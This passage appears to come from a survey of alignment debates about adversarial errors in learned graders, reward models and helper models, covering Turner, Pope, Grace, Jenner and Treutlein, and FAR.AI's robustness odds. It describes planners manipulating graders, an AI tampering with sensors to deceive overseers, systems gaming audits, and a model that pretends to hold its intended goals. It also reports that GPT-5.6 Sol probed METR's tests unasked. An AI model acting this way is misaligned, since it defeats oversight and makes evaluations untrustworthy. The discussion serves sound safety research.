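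Attacks on image classifiers are at the far end of this range, since they reliably find errors that random noise almost never hits. For harmful aims, ordinary training is near the other end, where Shlegeris puts it, but it does not sample evenly from all possible networks. On the concentric spheres, ordinary training introduced errors into a network that had none, because this lowered the average loss. The relevant frequency is that of harmful aims among the networks training tends to reach, which is hard to estimate.

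Training a policy against a reward model lies in between. Gao and colleagues measured distance with a scale based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is in effect a scale of $k$. Training makes errors that earn a high score more frequent and has no systematic effect on the rest. Once training has gone far enough, a reward model's over-generous errors therefore call for worst-case analysis, while its other errors matter only as often as they occur.

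### A planner that wants high grades

Planning is harder to classify, because it depends on what the system is planning for. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner criticised a common design in which one part of an AI proposes plans, another part grades them, and the proposer's only aim is a high grade. If the engineers want diamonds, for example, the grade might be the number of diamonds an extremely intelligent person would expect the plan to produce. Turner argues that such an agent aims for the grade rather than for diamonds, so a plan that misleads the imagined judge serves its aim as well as a plan that makes diamonds.

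He illustrated this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise a child who wants to work hard, or a child who wants to do whatever she would judge to be hard work. While the boy is less clever than his mother, the two children behave alike. As he grows cleverer, the child who wants good judgements notices patterns in her judgements. For example, she has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realising it, gives slightly better marks to plans that keep her son near the teacher. Eventually he finds plans that earn very high marks and involve no work. The child who wants to work hard has no reason to look for such plans.

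Turner calls the underlying problem the optimizer's curse, another name for the winner's curse, and notes that its severity varies. A person choosing among three research projects may misjudge one because of a bad mood, but this does little harm. In the earlier example with bell curves, a wider search brought more error but also more real value, so it was still worthwhile.

Turner's conclusion therefore also requires plans whose scores are wrong by far more than any real difference in value. He expects such plans to exist wherever the space of plans is large. For example, if the judges are people who study each plan for years, some long sequence of actions will probably confuse or manipulate them into giving a huge score. This is plausible because image attacks easily find such errors in networks, but it is an extrapolation from pictures to plans.

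Turner also considered ways to rescue the design. Engineers could improve the grader along with the planner, on the theory that checking a plan is easier than making one, but Turner argued that this stops being true once the planner has information about how the grader works and is optimizing to get past it. They could accept any plan that scores above a high threshold, but many harmful plans might pass too. They could also choose at random from the top-scoring share of plans, where the $kp$ limit applies. This helps only if harmful plans are rare in the distribution the system starts from, and Turner saw no obvious distribution with this property.

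He proposes abandoning the design. He calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural", and thinks engineers can train an AI that values diamonds themselves. He accepts the use of grades during training, as a teacher might use them, but objects to a finished system that makes plans in order to get a good grade.

### Whether every planner does the same

Critics replied that Turner's distinction makes less difference than he thinks. In a typical reinforcement learning agent, a value network estimates how good an outcome is, a model of the world predicts where actions lead, and a search returns the action with the highest estimate. If the value network gives an absurdly high estimate to some strange outcome, the search will tend to find it. The critics concluded that the search therefore acts as an adversary, whatever the engineers meant the agent to value.

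Turner's defenders answered that a planning component is only a tool that an agent uses to get what it wants. An agent that can reflect at all on how it plans knows that its estimates can be wrong, so it would have no reason to spend effort searching for the plan that most inflates them.

Turner's approach removes a motive for corrupting the evaluator, but it doesn't correct a value that the agent has learned wrongly, as an example from the same debate shows. An agent that wants a million dollars considers tampering with its own value network so that it will later believe it has the money. The network is still intact during planning and predicts that the agent will end up with no money, so the agent rejects the plan. But suppose that flawed training has left the agent valuing counterfeit notes as highly as real ones. It will then print counterfeits and be satisfied with them, which is not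 what its trainers wanted.

Another critic observed that any plan that achieves something difficult has gone through strong selection, however the system thinks internally, so a proposal for alignment should explain why that selection favours good outcomes. This critic thought a perfect goal inside the agent was no more realistic than a perfect grader outside it. Turner replied that values do not have to be perfect. He thought an agent with a decent person's present values would do about as well as one with the values that person would hold after long reflection. A further objection was that Turner was really arguing against simple, fixed graders. A grader made of a billion remembered judgements could lose a few of them and still work, so Turner's approach is not the only one that can tolerate small flaws.

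KataGo plays better the more it searches, which gives Turner's side some support, though the final score of each game corrected its evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for weaknesses in METR's tests without being asked, which is evidence for the critics. Its behaviour cannot show whether it was aiming at the score or had simply learned that such tricks work.

### People who stay away from their own errors

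A view that alignment researchers associate with Quintin Pope uses humans as its example. It holds that nobody's values would survive a perfect search for the situations that bring out the worst in them. On this view, most people stay decent because they don't conduct that search and they avoid the bad situations they know about. For example, a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday house, where he loses his temper and becomes abusive, can keep away from the house if he knows this and is somewhere else.

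Similarly, users can push ChatGPT into behaviour its makers tried to prevent, but the model does not steer conversations there by itself, so people who are not trying to break it are mostly unaffected. Redwood Research's injury filter also failed far more readily under a deliberate search than on random passages.

Replies to this view began by pointing out that a search can do damage without hostility. Suppose the home-made rules of a role-playing game accidentally let players mix bread, garlic and a healing potion into an explosive that kills every enemy. Players who bear the organiser no ill will can find this recipe just by exploring the rules thoroughly, and the epic battles the organiser had planned then never happen.

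One participant distinguished two requirements for a measure $X$ of the thing people want, $Y$. If an adversary is trying to raise $X$ while lowering $Y$, $X$ has to remain a good guide to $Y$ despite those efforts. Without an adversary, it is enough that strong selection for $X$ still brings a comparable amount of $Y$. This weaker requirement answers much of John_Maxwell's complaint that Goodhart's law has no adversary. But if $X$ and $Y$ compete for the same limited resource, raising $X$ lowers $Y$ even though nobody wants that, and the weaker requirement becomes nearly as demanding as the stronger one.

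The human example is also less reassuring than it looks, because people have rarely faced a strong search for their errors. If a genie wrote a 30,000-word book perfectly optimized to convince readers that it contained the solution to alignment, they would be convinced, but their conviction would be no evidence that the solution worked. Less extreme cases already occur. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points to cult members who gave up their possessions, their liberty and sometimes their lives, even though humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them. Most people's decency is also average-case evidence, since it has been observed mostly when their opponents were no cleverer than they were.

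Those who share Pope's view also deny that strong optimization must produce a system that itself optimizes strongly. Training heavily optimized GPT-3, an early large language model, to predict text accurately, but the finished model does not seek out easily predicted text and would not choose it if asked to pick its own training material. However, GPT-3 learned only to continue text, whereas Sol had a score to pursue through a long task.

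Pope traced the question back to what training rewards. He said people like ice cream because eating it triggers a reward in the brain, which makes them more likely to eat it again. A person who never got that reward would not acquire the habit. He concluded that AI engineers should not reward bad actions, though he admitted that this is hard when even the makers of a learned reward don't know its exact form. A critic answered that the advice amounts to using the true reward function, which nobody has.

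The two agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary and that the training process is not one. They appeared to disagree about how many of the possible choices of loss function and training data would produce a misaligned AI. That is a question about frequency, in Shlegeris's sense, and adversarial examples provide little evidence about it.

### Drawing a face and scoring a face

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) questioned whether learned values would contain serious errors. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.) Yudkowsky had called human value fragile because leaving out one component, such as boredom, could ruin the result. Grace replied that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet image generators do not leave out the nose. She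 found almost no obvious errors on a website of computer-generated portraits, though she had once seen a face made of neon green goo.

Grace argued that a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but that systems that learn from examples make smaller errors. She thought that if an AI learned her values as well as existing systems have learned faces, it might well carry them out better than she does. She acknowledged one serious danger, that training might produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goals.

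Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that some small errors are harmless, and the reason is simple to prove. Let $U$ be the true value of an outcome and $U'$ the learned estimate, and suppose that they never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $s^*$ be the truly best outcome and $s'$ the one that the estimate ranks highest. Then

$$U(s')\ \ge\ U'(s')-\varepsilon\ \ge\ U'(s^*)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ U(s^*)-2\varepsilon.$$

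If the error in the estimate is at most $\varepsilon$ on every outcome, choosing by the estimate is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than choosing by the true value, however hard the system searches. A small average error does not guarantee a small error on every outcome.

Jenner and Treutlein worry about large errors in a few situations, such as when an AI tampers with all the sensors so that the people watching believe everything is fine. A reward learned from human approval might be right in nearly every normal situation and still give this one the highest score. They argue that generated portraits provide no evidence about such cases, because a generator only has to produce samples like those it learned from. To get results better than any example, engineers would have to optimize against a model that scores faces, and the image that such a model scores highest does not look like a face.

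In the discussion that followed, one commenter called the comparison confused because nobody uses a generator that way. With its random input set to zero, a typical generator produces its most probable face, which looks normal. The reply was that an AI with a task needs the best outcome, not the most probable one. For example, a language model's most probable essay, adjusted for length, is one word repeated over and over, so someone who wants a really good essay needs a reliable judge of good essays instead.

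The defender of generators then proposed that an AI could plan the way some image generators draw, by combining a model of realistic futures with a model that scores them. The first model would keep the search away from absurd plans. The critic agreed that this method works for faces but thought that it works by giving up quality for typicality. The critic predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would struggle to produce decent faces, if it could at all, however well the scoring model steered it. Good futures may be as unfamiliar to the planner as faces would be to that generator. The defender answered that the system could retrain on its own plans as they became more unusual, and that people manage to plan strange futures.

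Later experiments support the critic more than the defender. Gao's penalty for moving away from the initial policy, a device of this kind, acted like early stopping in those experiments and brought no extra true reward. In the 2026 comparison of robust networks with people, a search confined to what an image generator could produce still found the networks' errors. However, that search targeted pictures on which two networks disagreed, so it was more adversarial than a planner's search would be.

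None of this refutes Grace's narrower claim. Trained models do capture complicated things such as faces without leaving out obvious parts, as several people on both sides accepted. But a model can represent what people value and still be a poor target for a powerful search, and it can also represent those values without being motivated by them. The argument over faces concerns only the first of these problems.

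### Which helper models would come under attack

FAR.AI's 2023 post put the question separately to each of the main proposals for alignment. Most of them use a helper model to train or check a main system, as reward training uses a reward model. The post rated, by its own admission subjectively, how able the main system would be to exploit errors in the helper and how strong its incentive would be:

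| Proposal | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge, for example by debating | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation followed by repeated amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial testing | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

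The incentive to exploit the helper's errors is high when its score is the training signal, because training then rewards whatever exploits them. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the adversary may be just gradient descent. Shlegeris's remark that gradient descent is not trying to kill anyone is compatible with this, since optimizing only for high scores will still find cases that the helper mistakenly scores too high.

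A system that imitates people is trained only to match their examples, and at worst it copies them too closely. Its ability stops at roughly the human level. Amplification, the core of Christiano's plan, goes beyond that level by having copies of the imitator consult one another. Each copy has a reason to avoid sending the others questions likely to make them fail, so of the five proposals this one most resembles Pope's picture of people who avoid trouble. But the copies also have unusually good information about their own weaknesses, and one corrupted answer can spread to the others.

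Auditing tools do not supply a training signal, so nothing directly rewards a system for fooling them. Repeated training still creates some indirect pressure. A company that has paid for an expensive training run will not scrap the system after one failed check. It will adjust the training and try again, and each attempt gives the system another chance to pass for the wrong reason. The post's example is adversarial training that produced networks with masked gradients.

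The post rated the main system's ability to exploit auditing tools as low because the system would know little about the tests and could not probe them by trial and error. In METR's software tasks, Sol learned about the tests and probed them, although those tests were ordinary programs and a better set-up might have prevented this. Still, the low rating looks too optimistic for any system that can run code close to the tool auditing it.

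### FAR.AI's odds of a robust AI

The same post estimated when researchers would solve adversarial robustness. It set a low bar, counting the problem as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. A system that a trickster could talk into giving away 10% more in a trade would pass. Even so, the post gave only a one-in-five chance that this would happen before transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the world economy:

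| Adversarial robustness is solved | Probability given in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

An early solution could come from an unexpected insight, or from systems that become robust as they become more capable. The post conceded that many errors of current systems come from incompetence, and that truly intelligent machines might not make them. According to the post, this argument would appeal most to people who think such machines are decades away. Anyone who expects them soon has to explain why the next ten years of research would solve a problem that the previous ten had not.

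The post based its case for a solution after transformative AI on money, automated research and the history of cryptography. For decades codebreakers defeated nearly every cipher, including many on both sides in the Second World War. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 lasted until 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, has withstood intense study. Researchers might likewise find one image defence that is hard to discover but very hard to break. The argument that the problem will never be solved is that better machine learning helps attackers as much as defenders, and that human intelligence has not made people immune to manipulation.

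*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggested checking progress by comparing the trend in robust accuracy with the trend in ordinary accuracy, which the image records now make possible. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network scored about 51 points lower under attack than an ordinary network scored on unaltered pictures. By July 2026 the gap between the best robust network and the best ordinary one was about 24 points, so robustness has been catching up on small pictures. The evidence from Go and language models is less encouraging, because each round of defence still left errors that a new attacker could find with a fraction of the defender's effort. That evidence fits a late solution or none, to which the post gave 80%, better than it fits an early one.

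If a solution came late, there would be a period when systems were powerful but still easy to exploit. According to the post, developers could manage outside attackers during that time by training a system on an isolated network or restricting who uses it. Isolation does not protect the helper models, because they have to interact with the system they supervise. If a solution never came, even an AI with good aims could be tricked into acting against the people it serves, and governments might have to deter such attacks by threatening retaliation.

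FAR.AI therefore put most of its hope in what it called fault-tolerant alignment, methods that still work when the helper models have exploitable errors. It thought robustness research had made modest progress despite a great deal of attention, while few people were working on fault tolerance. Turner wanted to build systems that don't try to maximize a grade, so that no robust grader would be needed, whereas FAR.AI wanted to limit the damage when a grader fails. FAR.AI considered its approach plausibly workable but in need of further development.
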